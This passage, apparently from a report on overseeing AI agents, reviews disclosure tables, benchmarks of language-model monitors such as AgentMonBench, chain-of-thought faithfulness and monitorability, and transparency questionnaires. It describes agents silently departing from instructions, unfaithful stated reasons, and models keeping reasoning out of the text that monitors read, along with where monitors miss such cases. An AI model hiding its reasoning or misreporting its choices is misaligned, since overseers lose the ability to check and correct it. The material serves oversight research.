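| Level 1: goals and actions | Goal: one traveller at the client's office in Madrid by 10:00 on Thursday 12 November. Plan: fly via Frankfurt on Wednesday evening, one hotel night, direct flight home on Thursday at 15:00. Status: seat and room on hold, nothing paid. | Ines has no seat. |
| Level 2: reasoning | Hotel: the closest to the client's registered address. Outbound flight: the cheapest on Wednesday evening. | The meeting is at the client's other office, across the city. |
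| Level 3: projected outcomes | Leave the client by 12:30 to catch the flight home. | The meeting lasts until 14:00. |
| Level 3: uncertainty | About one chance in five of missing the connection in Frankfurt. The next flight lands in Madrid at 09:50 on Thursday. | The risk is too high for a meeting at 10:00. |
| Assumptions | The request does not mention bags. Assumed hand luggage only. | They are bringing a demonstration model that has to go in the hold. |
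| Searches that found nothing | Looked in the shared drive for a list of approved hotels and found none. Hotel not checked against company rules. | The list is on a staff website that the agent cannot open. |
| Departures from instructions | Requested: refundable fare. On hold: non-refundable fare, because refundable ones exceed €700. | The client has moved this meeting once already, so she would rather exceed the budget. |

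The traveller catches most of these errors because she has information the agent lacks. She can check "leave by 12:30" against the meeting in her diary, which she couldn't do with a score for the plan's quality.

A designer could fit assumptions into the situation awareness-based model, as part of the reasoning or the uncertainty. Bhaskara describes a planning agent that did this. Its display showed that nobody knew how long a search for a man would take, and that the agent assumed he would be found quickly. That assumption was about the world, whereas the one about luggage is about what the traveller meant, and an agent could hold it without being uncertain about anything.

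Unsuccessful searches are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the plan. Without a row for them, a hotel that nobody checked looks the same as one that passed the check.

Lyons comes closest to addressing departures from instructions. He argues that users should know that a robot may override their directives, and when and why it would do so. He treats this as part of the robot's general philosophy, which a user could learn in training. The traveller needs to know specifically that the agent has replaced the fare she asked for on this booking. The simplest way to show this is to put her instruction and the agent's action side by side.

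Johnson and colleagues' method could produce all of these rows if the designer had thought of luggage and hotel lists when breaking the task into parts. But a general-purpose agent breaks each request into parts itself, so no designer will have rated them all beforehand. A workable substitute is to require the agent to report assumptions, unsuccessful searches and departures on every task, and to write "none" where there are none. Someone may then have to check whether "none" is true.

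### What builders mean by transparency

The people who build these systems have different ideas of transparency. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had each built a system of several cooperating language-model agents and used it at work. Eight had technical jobs and five were in roles such as product management and design.

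Some people wanted users to know the limits of the system. One pointed out that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't. Others thought it was too early to offer users much transparency, and wanted developers to have it so they could find faults. One developer wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision, because that information could have become corrupted at that point. Another wanted an audit log showing what information the agents fetched and why, how they chose their tools, and how they interacted. People who worked under strict compliance rules wanted to trace how data was used, and others associated transparency with open code that outsiders could run themselves.

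Naik and colleagues group these wishes by audience: developers, users, and those responsible for governance. Their needs can conflict. A complete record may overwhelm a user, while a summary that suits the user may leave out what an auditor needs. This is a reason to start from the decisions a particular overseer has to make, since a display meant for everyone has no obvious limit on what to include.

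The catch-22 in the title comes from a participant who thought transparency was crucial to long-term trust but doubted that it mattered much to early customers, who first want proof that the system works. Another participant said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late, because an investigator can't recover an exchange between two agents that the system never recorded. A company has to decide what to log beforehand, even if it intends to look at the logs only after accidents.

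All 13 participants worked for the same company and had built what they described. Their answers show what builders value, but someone who has to approve the work of an agent they didn't build might ask for different things.

### Finding what the agent left out

If an agent does not report its assumptions and departures, another program might find them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called AgentMonBench, which has three sets of 100 examples. A language model acts as the monitor and has to identify consequential choices in software work that a user would want to check, and point to the evidence for them.

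To build the SpecGAP set, Sun and colleagues took finished programs with detailed task documents and deleted 484 requirements from the documents, usually four or five from each. The monitor has to identify program behaviour that the shortened document doesn't specify. To someone who has only that document, such behaviour looks like an assumption the agent never mentioned. One deleted requirement covered how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, a choice that could reverse the models' ranking.

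SilentSwap leaves the document complete but changes the program so that it departs from the document in five places. For example, one program should accept only exact matches as correct answers, but now accepts answers with a similar meaning. Sun and colleagues kept a change only if the program still passed its existing tests and failed a new test written to expose that change. The billing function that ignores refunds has the same kind of mismatch.

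FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between people and coding agents. In each session, the user objected to a decision the agent had made, such as deleting saved data while tidying up. The monitor gets only the part of the session before the objection and has to identify that decision.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. Each model worked once from the raw material and once from a graph of activities, which fixed rules had produced from that material, with links back to the sources. In the graph of a session, for example, each activity consists of a demand and the agent's actions and response. All scores range from 0 to 1.

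| Set | What the monitor has to do | Lowest and highest score, raw material | Lowest and highest score, graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing requirements | 0.123 to 0.494 | 0.218 to 0.558 |
| SilentSwap | Explain how the behaviour changed | 0.125 to 0.690 | 0.155 to 0.730 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identify the decision the user objected to | 0.258 to 0.513 | 0.280 to 0.518 |

The graph helped in most comparisons, but even the best monitors missed or misdescribed a lot. Monitors also did worse on longer sessions. Averaged over three monitors working from raw material, the share of FeedbackTrace examples in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 0.667 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.422 in the longest. Monitors could also find the evidence without explaining it correctly. On SilentSwap, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash located the altered code better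 with the graph than with a rival code-retrieval method (0.492 against 0.344), but explained the alterations slightly worse (0.155 against 0.178).

These scores may understate what monitors can do, because six of the eight models ran with reasoning switched off and the other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, ran with it on a low setting. Those two had the highest scores with the graph in all but one or two comparisons of the kind in the table's first two rows. Two other language models graded the answers shown here, so the scores are not simple counts of errors caught. Human reviewers checked the reference answers, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the items.

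A less obvious limitation of FeedbackTrace is that it contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. It can't include the choices that no user noticed, which may be the ones that matter most for oversight.

The benchmark's labels can help a designer keep a list of assumptions from growing too long. Sun and colleagues label a decision as one the agent must disclose if it violates an explicit constraint, changes the meaning of the task, risks substantial rework, or would probably change the user's choice. The non-refundable fare clearly qualifies, but a choice between two equally good aisle seats does not.

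They also built the graph into a review tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, a check of a connection to an outside service passed because the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. In another, examples reserved for evaluation were in the training data and produced an apparent improvement. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the tool and in none without it. Because the five cases were selected, they show that such a review can work but not how often it would.

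### When a clear account is untrue

An agent can fill in every row of the trip table and still mislead the traveller. It generates the explanation "cheapest on Wednesday evening" as it does any other text, so the explanation may not reflect what made it choose the flight.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives overseers an unusual opportunity to monitor models. On hard enough tasks, a model has to use the text as working memory, so people can read some of the reasoning that drives its behaviour. They warn that this opportunity is fragile, because further training could make the text less legible, especially if developers reward reasoning that looks good, and future models might reason without words. They therefore want developers to measure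 how well the text supports monitoring and publish the results.

Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because nobody can read off a model's real reasons and compare them with its stated ones. Researchers instead change the model's input and observe how its answer and stated reasoning respond. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old, and a model may have more need to write down its reasoning on harder tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The method still works for any agent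 whose input the tester can change.

A more practical measure is monitorability, which is whether a monitor that reads the chain of thought can correctly predict something about the model's behaviour. The chain of thought can leave out a good deal and still be monitorable, as long as it contains what the monitor needs. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) uses three kinds of test. The monitor must tell whether a change to the input affected the model's behaviour, which method the model used to solve a problem, or whether the finished work has a certain property, such as cheating on a test.

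They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of problem cases it flags by the share of harmless cases it passes. A monitor that flags 80% of the problems and passes 90% of the harmless cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it passes no harmless cases. In their results, monitors generally did better when the model reasoned for longer, and reading the chain of thought was more effective than seeing only actions and final answers.

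Such results can go out of date when a new model is released. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had decreased. Some experiments have also found that models can keep relevant reasoning out of the text a monitor reads. An organisation that relies on reading an agent's reasoning should therefore ask for a measurement of the model it uses, and ask again whenever the developer replaces that model. It should also find out which text the measurement covered, since some products show users only a summary of the chain of thought.

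### Checking stated reasons against the log

The other main source of evidence is the action log, in which software outside the model records each tool the agent used and the result. If the agent can't edit the log, it can't use persuasive writing to rationalise what it did there. But the log doesn't include the agent's reasons, so the traveller would have to guess whether the agent had forgotten her request for a refundable fare or weighed it against the budget.

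Sun and colleagues treat a tool call and its result as a single piece of evidence, because a log entry such as "book hotel" without a confirmed result proves only that the agent tried to book a room. Even a result can mislead, as the stored response from the outside service did, so the log should record where each result came from.

The two sources are most useful together, because the overseer can use the stated reasons to choose which log entries to look up. If the agent claims to have found no list of approved hotels, the log should contain a search of the shared drive with no results. If the log contains an "access denied" message instead, the list may well exist. If it contains no search, the agent's statement is false, and the traveller has reason to doubt its other statements. Software could make many of these comparisons before she sees the plan.

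The traveller can't tell from the log why the agent did something, but can test a stated reason the way researchers test faithfulness, by changing the circumstance that supposedly mattered. If the budget ruled out refundable fares, raising it to €900 should lead the agent to choose one, assuming one is available within that budget. If the agent holds the non-refundable fare again, the budget was probably not the whole reason. One repetition proves little, because the same request can produce different plans. The agent must not pay for anything during the test.

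Few people would go to this trouble over a flight, but an organisation could do it in advance for the kinds of decision it cares about most. For payments and other actions that are hard to undo, the overseer should also look for evidence that doesn't come from the agent's side. For example, the airline's confirmation shows how many seats it has reserved, on which flights and under what conditions, even if the agent's summary is wrong.

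## Measuring perceived transparency with questionnaires

An agent's account of its work can be complete and true and still confuse the people who oversee it. The usual way to find out whether it does is to ask them. Their answers measure perceived transparency, which depends on the person as well as the interface, so a designer can't determine it from the log.

How clear an agent seems to people matters because they act on that impression. An overseer who feels sure of the agent's next step has less reason to check it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) draws a parallel with a study in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. The researchers noticed this mismatch only because they measured both actual and perceived learning. With agents, the opposite mismatch is more worrying, where people feel they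 understand more than they do.

### Why one question is not enough

Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* that a single question, such as "Is the robot transparent?", can't cover every part of such a complex idea and gives inconsistent data. One person may take this question to mean whether the robot explains itself, and another whether they can tell what it will do next. So even if two people see a robot the same way, one could rate it 6 and the other 3.

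A more precise question, such as "How well could you predict this system?", helps only partly. Schuff and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from a single answer how closely it reflects the person's underlying feeling. With a scale, which is a set of statements about the same thing, they can check whether people's answers rise and fall together, as they should if they reflect the same feeling. People rate how far they agree with each statement, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average is their score.

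### Scoring the answers

Suppose 40 developers rate their agreement with four statements about the billing agent, from 1 to 7. Three are favourable, such as "It is clear to me what the agent does." The fourth is "I am unsure what the agent does", so agreement counts against the agent. Designers include such statements partly to offset some respondents' habit of agreeing with everything.

Before averaging the answers, researchers have to reverse those to the fourth statement by subtracting each from 8. If a developer answers 6, 5 and 6 to the favourable statements and 2 to the fourth, the 2 becomes 8 − 2 = 6, and the developer's score is (6 + 5 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 5.75.

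The team also needs to know whether the four statements belong together. The most common measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. It compares how widely people's answers to each statement vary with how widely their total scores vary. For k statements:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

If each of the four statements has a variance of 1.5, the variances add up to 6. If the total score has a variance of 15, then α = 4/3 × (1 − 6/15) = 0.80.

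The formula works because unrelated answers tend to cancel out when added up. If answers to the four statements were unrelated, the total score would have a variance of 6, and alpha would be zero. If each developer gave the same answer to all four, the variance would be 24 and alpha would be 1. If every pair of statements is equally related, forgetting to reverse the scores for the fourth statement reduces alpha in this example from 0.80 to zero.

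Angelopoulos and colleagues treat an alpha above 0.7 as evidence that a questionnaire is internally consistent. Such a questionnaire may still not measure transparency. For example, four differently worded questions about whether the agent is polite would probably have a high alpha.

### From 64 statements about robots to 26

Angelopoulos and colleagues built the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS) in three stages. They concluded from earlier definitions that a transparent robot is explainable, legible (people can make out what it is doing and what it intends) and predictable. They added "meta-understanding", which is how these qualities help a person understand the robot's workings. They then wrote 64 statements, 16 for each of the four concepts. They deliberately made many of the statements overlap so that they could keep the ones that worked best.

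In the next stage, 322 people each saw one version of an illustrated scenario, or vignette, in which a robot heads for its charging station, and then rated the robot on all 64 statements. There were eight versions because the robot's explainability, legibility and predictability could each be low or high.

The researchers used exploratory factor analysis to find out which statements belonged together, without specifying the groups beforehand. This method starts from the correlations between answers. If people who find it easy to foresee the robot's actions also tend to feel confident about its next moves, the two answers may have a common source, called a factor. The analysis looks for a small number of factors that would account for most of the correlations, and gives each statement a loading on each factor, a number that indicates how closely the two are related.

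Angelopoulos and colleagues removed statements with loadings below 0.4, statements that belonged almost equally to two factors, and factors with fewer than three statements. Five rounds of this left 31 statements in three groups, although the researchers had expected four. They then cut five statements that largely duplicated others. The final 26 fall into these groups:

- **Illegibility** (10 statements), for example "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me"
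- **Explainability** (7 statements), for example "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions"
- **Predictability** (9 statements), for example "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions"

Each group had an alpha of about 0.93. However, eight of the ten illegibility statements are negative, so this factor may partly reflect how people respond to negative wording. The only two negative statements in the predictability group also load noticeably on illegibility, which is consistent with this explanation.

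Groups of items found in one set of answers may be due to chance. The last stage therefore used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify the groups in advance and measure how well new answers fit them. Another 901 people, bringing the total to 1,223, watched a video of the humanoid robot Pepper behaving more or less transparently and rated it in English, German or Italian. People who saw the more transparent robot rated it about two points higher on the seven-point scale.

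The groups fitted the English and Italian answers acceptably, but the fit for the German answers fell short on several of the usual measures. Speakers of the three languages also seemed to use some statements differently, so people who find a robot equally transparent may give different ratings in different languages. A higher average in a company's Munich office doesn't necessarily mean that staff there find the robot clearer than their colleagues in London do.

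The first experiment also had weak convergent validity, meaning that statements intended to measure the same thing had too little in common. One measure of this is the average share of the variation in the statements that their factor explains, and the usual minimum is 0.5. The figure was 0.438 for illegibility and 0.463 for predictability. For explainability, the paper gives 0.438 in one place and 0.481 in another. Angelopoulos and colleagues kept the scale because a related measure of reliability was high. The second experiment supports their decision, since all its values were between 0.547 and 0.736.

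### Changing one feature moves every score

If the three scores measured separate things, making the robot more predictable would mainly raise its predictability score. The first experiment could test this because it varied each feature independently. The table gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a score that a change accounts for after excluding variation due to the other changes.

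| Score | Effect of changing explainability | Effect of changing legibility | Effect of changing predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Explainability | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Predictability | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Each change affected all three scores. Improving the explanations affected the predictability score more than making the robot more predictable did, and changing legibility had the smallest effect on every score, including the illegibility score.

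This has at least two possible interpretations. People may form one general impression of the robot and let it influence all their answers. Or explanations may actually help people predict what a robot will do, as in Verhagen and colleagues' example of the rescue robot that discloses why it searches for children first. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it only records how predictable the robot seemed. The three changes may also have differed in strength, so the table doesn't prove that explanations matter most in general. It does mean that a designer who gets a low predictability score can't tell from the score alone whether to change the robot's behaviour or its explanations.

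### Feeling able to predict a system

Schuff and colleagues developed a shorter scale that measures only perceived system predictability, which is how far users feel they can tell in advance what a system will do. They divide this feeling into three facets. The epistemic facet is whether the user has seen enough of the system. The aleatory facet is whether the system behaves consistently or partly at random. Even someone who knows everything about a die can be unable to predict the next throw. The effective facet is the overall feeling of being able to tell what the system will do.

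The researchers started with 60 statements, partly taken from interviews in which 40 people described what understanding or predicting an AI system meant to them. Six experts reviewed the statements, and 25 people then explained in their own words what each one meant and how they had chosen their answers. Some said they were neutral but had chosen 5 instead of 4, the neutral point, so the researchers gave every point on the scale a verbal label. They then used a study with 200 people to reduce the remaining 12 statements to the six below. The ratings are from their scoring example.

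| Facet | Statement | Example rating |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The system behaves in a predictable manner. | 4 |
| Effective | I can tell which responses the system will likely give. | 5 |
| Epistemic | I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves. | 3 |
| Epistemic | Based on past system responses, I know the responses the system will likely give me. | 3 |
| Aleatory | I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions. | 6 |
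| Aleatory | There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior. | 5 |

The overall score is 26 / 6 = 4.3, and the facet scores are 4.5, 3.0 and 5.5. This user sees a consistent pattern but hasn't seen enough of the system yet, so more practice would probably help more than changes to the system. Such clear differences between facets may be rare, though. In the study, the facet scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.90, and the researchers consider a single overall score justified.

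Each of the 200 people in that study rated one of five imaginary systems that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. A consistent system scored about two points higher than a largely random one, but four of the ten comparisons between systems showed no significant difference. Alpha was 0.96, so high that the six statements must partly repeat one another.

Another 200 people took part in a study with a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It added up scores for individual words and handled negation badly, so it classified "Not bad!" as negative. Participants saw 20 short reviews with the program's decisions, predicted its decisions for new reviews, and then filled in the questionnaire. Some also saw how much each word had counted, either as coloured highlighting or as a bar chart. For two groups of 25, the researchers added random noise to the word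 scores.

The correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05. But when the researchers adjusted for trust, time taken and other factors and allowed for curved relationships, they found that people who thought the program was more predictable made moderately better predictions, while people who trusted it more made worse ones. Since perceived predictability and trust rose together (correlation 0.56), their opposite relationships with accuracy may have offset each other in the simple correlation. A manager who has only the questionnaire scores can't make these adjustments and should assume the scores are almost useless for identifying who can predict the system.

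People who saw highlighted words rated the program as more predictable than people who saw the same information in bar charts, but they were no better at predicting it, and they trusted it less. Random noise made people's predictions worse but did not significantly change their ratings. With 25 people in each noisy group, the study could have missed a small change in ratings.

Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistook it for knowledge of the program. With coloured shapes, participants had no opinion of their own about the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the same mistake is a particular risk with agents that do familiar work. A developer who knows that refunds should reduce a balance may find a billing agent predictable because the correct behaviour is obvious, without knowing what the agent will do.

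### Perceiving, understanding and predicting in six items

The Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale is broader. It measures how far users feel that a system enables them to perceive, understand and predict how it processes information. These three parts, named transparency, understandability and predictability, are adapted from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Each part has two statements, which users rate from 1 to 6.

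Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, tested the SIPA scale on systems that people already used. They surveyed 317 users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and 230 Spotify users, who first had the service create a radio station from a song they chose. Alpha was 0.93 for the app and 0.91 for Spotify. Scores correlated moderately with trust (0.53 for the app and 0.30 for Spotify). Schuff and colleagues separately found a correlation of 0.86 between SIPA and their own scale, so in practice the two overlap a great deal.

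The Spotify users also completed a plain-language version of SIPA, which was no quicker to answer and which they rated no better. It correlated with the standard version at only 0.52, although two scales this consistent could have reached about 0.9 if they had measured the same thing. Small changes in wording can therefore change what a scale measures, which supports Schrills and colleagues' rule that researchers may adapt the instructions but not the statements. Their paper prints identical English statements for both versions, probably by mistake. Anyone using the scale should check the wording against Schrills and Franke's *Examining Subjective Information Processing Awareness in Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* (2023), which the paper cites as the source.

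In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) used SIPA to evaluate a robot controlled by a language model. The robot had a movable head with eyes on a screen. In one condition, the eyes turned towards whatever the robot was attending to. In the other, they also displayed a mirror image of it, so a person could see if the robot was about to put a bottle on the wrong plate. Each of the 33 participants gave the robot three instructions in each condition and said "stop" if it made a mistake, which it did in two of the three trials.

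The mean SIPA score was 4.9 with the mirrored eyes and 3.42 without them, a large difference on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 6. Participants also stopped the robot earlier, after 9.47 seconds on average instead of 10.32. This change in behaviour makes the ratings more credible, though it was modest compared with the difference in scores. Most participants seemed to notice when the robot looked at the wrong plate, but waited for its arm to move before they said anything.

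The experiment also lasted only about five minutes per condition, and most participants were students or researchers in engineering and the natural sciences. Each person saw both pairs of eyes, so some may have guessed which pair the researchers hoped would do better. The mirrored eyes show where the robot is looking but not how it reached its decision. Krüger and colleagues report only the overall score, so we can't tell whether people felt they understood the robot's decisions or only that they could see what it was attending to.

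### Choosing a scale for an agent

Hoffman and colleagues' explanation satisfaction scale is narrower than SIPA. Schrills and colleagues point out that the scale evaluates the explanation itself, whereas SIPA concerns what the system as a whole enables a person to understand. An agent could therefore score high on satisfaction for a pleasing summary even if its user doesn't know what it did in the previous hour.

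| Scale | What people rate | Statements and dimensions | Validation | Fitness for language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOROS | A robot's behaviour | 26 statements on illegibility, explainability and predictability | 1,223 people who saw pictures or videos of robots, in three languages | Covers explanations and next steps, but someone would have to reword and revalidate it |
| Perceived System Predictability | How predictable a system seems | 6 statements on epistemic, aleatory and effective predictability | 400 people, with a shape classifier and a review classifier | General wording and useful for systems that vary from run to run, but not yet tested on language models |
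| SIPA | A system's information processing | 6 statements on transparency, understandability and predictability | 547 users of a contact-tracing app or a music service | Broad coverage, but assumes that the system presents one result at the end |
| Explanation satisfaction | An explanation | Satisfaction with the explanation | Bears on explanations, not on whole systems | Suits a summary or stated reason, but misses actions the agent never mentions |

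For most agents, SIPA seems the best starting point because its parts correspond closely to how inspectable, understandable and predictable an agent seems. Its main drawback is that it refers to a single result, defined in the instructions as the output that the system presents at the end. An agent that books travel may have reserved a seat and a room long before it presents anything. The team could specify in the instructions which result people should have in mind, such as the plan awaiting approval.

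The predictability scale is a better choice for measuring whether people feel better able to predict the agent's behavior after a few weeks of use. With either scale, the team should compare versions of the same agent, since nobody has established what score is high enough for safe oversight.

### Ratings before and after use

Many of the ratings behind these scales come from people who looked at a system without working with it. In the clearest example, TOROS, participants saw only pictures or a video. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that this controls exactly what people see, and they leave tests with real interaction to later research.

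Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, found that opinions can change once people use a system. Their program, the E-meter, estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only an overall meter, while a more transparent version also coloured each word by its effect on the result. The 74 users first watched animations of both versions and predicted that the more transparent one would be more accurate (mean rating 4.57, against 4.24 for the other). They then used each version to write about their own emotional experiences. Afterwards, their ratings of accuracy and trust didn't differ significantly between versions, and they split 37 to 37 over which they would rather use again.

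Some users found the coloured words distracting. Others lost confidence when they saw individual mistakes. One remained bothered that the program treated "isolated" as unimportant, although the word expressed that person's most negative thought. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain meter said they liked it because it took the whole text into account, but both versions used the same model, which considered only individual words. Hiding the details had led these users to think better of the program and to misunderstand how it worked.

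Springer and Whittaker asked about accuracy, trust and preference rather than transparency, so ratings of transparency might have held up better. But people who have only watched a demonstration are largely rating what they expect. A company should collect ratings after people have overseen real tasks, including some that went wrong, and repeat the questionnaire later.

### Leading statements and false explanations

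The wording can also push ratings up. The TOROS statement "The robot's explanations for its actions are straightforward" makes sense only if the robot has explained something, but any answer from a person who saw no explanation still goes into the average. All the statements in SIPA and the six-item predictability scale are favourable, so someone who tends to agree with any statement will rate the system highly. TOROS handles this better because it includes unfavourable statements, whose scores are reversed. Adding such statements to the other scales would mean validating those scales again.

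A harder problem is that an explanation can earn high ratings by being plausible, whether or not it is true. Schuff and colleagues cite an image-classification experiment in which participants thought the system was less accurate when its explanations were implausible. They also cite evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong answers. The Madrid traveller might give top marks to "cheapest on Wednesday evening" because it is short, clear and plausible, even if the agent chose the flight for another reason.

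These scales can't detect this because none of their questions has a wrong answer. Schrills and colleagues suggest comparing SIPA scores with measures of performance, such as how well people predict the agent's next action, to find out whether people overestimate what they know. A team can also test its questionnaire by giving one group a faithful explanation and another a plausible false one. If both groups give similar ratings, the team shouldn't treat a high score as evidence that people understand the agent.

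## Testing what overseers understand and can predict

A test of understanding uses questions with right and wrong answers, so feeling well informed is not enough to score well. The questions can cover what the agent is doing now or what it will do next.

### Stopping the task to ask questions

Human-factors researchers often test situation awareness with a freeze probe. A person works with a simulated system until the experimenter stops it without warning and hides the display. The person then answers questions at each of Endsley's three levels: perceiving, understanding and projecting. The experimenter marks the answers against the true state of the simulation when it stopped, then restarts it. The standard version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

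Suppose an experimenter freezes the trip to Madrid just after the agent has put a non-refundable seat on hold.

| Level | Question for the traveller | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which reservations is the agent holding? | The airline's and hotel's confirmations |
| Understanding | Does the plan meet every condition you set? | Her request, next to the fare conditions |
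| Projecting | What will the agent do if you don't reply? | What it does when the experimenter lets it continue |

An experimenter testing understanding has no reliable way to mark answers to "Why did the agent choose this fare?", because the agent's stated reason may not be its actual reason.

Each level is best reported separately, because different results can add up to the same total. With four questions per level, a traveller who gets four, one and one right has the same total as one who gets two right at every level. The first traveller read the screen correctly but mostly missed what it means for the trip.

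The reference page *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that experimenters ask questions during the task because people asked afterwards forget, reconstruct what happened and generalise too much. Freezing the task at random times also makes it hard to prepare for the questions. The freezes could themselves change how people work, but Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reported two studies in which they did not interfere with normal behaviour.

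A more persistent objection is that freeze probes depend on memory. A traveller who knows where to look up the fare conditions could fail a question about them and still oversee the booking well. When an agent leaves a trace, it makes sense to ask overseers some questions with the trace hidden and others with it open.

The method also assumes that someone is watching the agent. Freezing a coding agent while its developer answers email would mostly measure the developer's inattention. A better time is after the developer has reviewed the code and before they decide whether to accept it. If nobody can pause the task, the experimenter can ask single questions while it continues, but will have time for fewer.

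### Asking people to rate their own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids the interruption by having people rate their own awareness, usually after the task. In its common short form, the score is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation seems to require, and supply is how much the person feels able to give. Suppose an operator rates understanding at 5, demand at 5 and supply at 4, for a score of 4. If a calmer-looking display lowers the demand rating to 3, the score rises to 6, even though the operator has learned nothing.

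In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021), Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues used SART with 18 students, who worked in pairs to direct nine robots from tablets. Each student tried four displays, ranging from one with no feedback to one with status information both on the robots and around the edges of the screen. Ratings of the quantity and quality of information differed significantly between displays and were highest for the display that showed the most. Ratings of familiarity with the situation and spare mental capacity did not differ significantly. The students evidently noticed that some displays showed more, but we can't tell from their ratings whether they knew which robot was in trouble.

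Self-ratings can diverge from probe scores because people don't know what they have missed. A traveller who hasn't noticed that Ines has no seat has no reason to lower her rating. The outcome can also affect ratings collected at the end. If the trip goes smoothly, she may believe she followed the booking closely.

### What 34 navigators understood, and how quickly

Ships that steer themselves would still need people to supervise them. The research for the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* included observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what information such supervisors would need. In 2024, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues published a controlled experiment from the same project as *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*.

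In the experiment, 34 nautical navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The researchers created 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input parameters.

Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic raised workload and slowed comprehension whatever the display showed. It also reduced awareness, but transparency cancelled this effect on navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning, which improved even in heavy traffic.

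But when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. Researchers call this measure time to comprehension. It means little without an accuracy score, because someone who quickly misreads the display also gets a good time.

The delay matters more when the overseer has less time. If reading the reasons takes an extra ten seconds, that is most of the time available to a navigator who has 15 seconds before the last safe turn, but very little for one who has ten minutes. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution in time-critical uses. A designer could show the decision first and keep the reasons one tap away, but would have to test whether people under pressure open them.

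The navigators' job was to interpret the display, so they were presumably paying attention to it. The experiment therefore didn't test Bainbridge's worry about people who monitor a system that rarely fails.

They may not carry over to other displays either. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) used freeze probes to test labels, diagrams and simulations that showed navigators what a similar system was doing. The displays did not improve awareness uniformly across the three levels. Participants preferred the ones that helped them project what would happen, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

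### Predicting the agent's next move

New users often don't know what to expect when they send an agent a request. This was generally true of the participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), none of whom had used one before. A prediction test measures whether people get better at anticipating what an agent will do. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how accurately people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations.

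*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) includes a simple version of the test for agents. Participants watched three earlier runs by a scripted agent, saw the first 19 actions of a new run, and predicted the next five, a limit set to avoid tiring them. A company could do the same with recorded sessions of its coding agent by stopping the replay before an important step, asking the developer which of several possible actions the agent took next, and checking the answer against the recording.

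The screen must not reveal that answer during the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that explanations in ordinary language can reveal the model's output if people see them during the test. If an agent displays "Next: reserve the hotel", overseers can read its next action instead of predicting it. One remedy is to show explanations while people learn about the agent and remove them for the test. If overseers will always see the agent's plan, it would be more useful to ask them when the agent will depart from it.

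People also get some answers right by luck. Suppose a developer predicts 12 actions, choosing from three options each time, and gets nine right. Guessing would produce four correct answers on average, so the corrected score is the share of the remaining eight that the developer gained:

(9 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 0.63

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative score is worse. Someone choosing at random would get nine or more right only about 0.4% of the time, so this developer very probably knows something about the agent.

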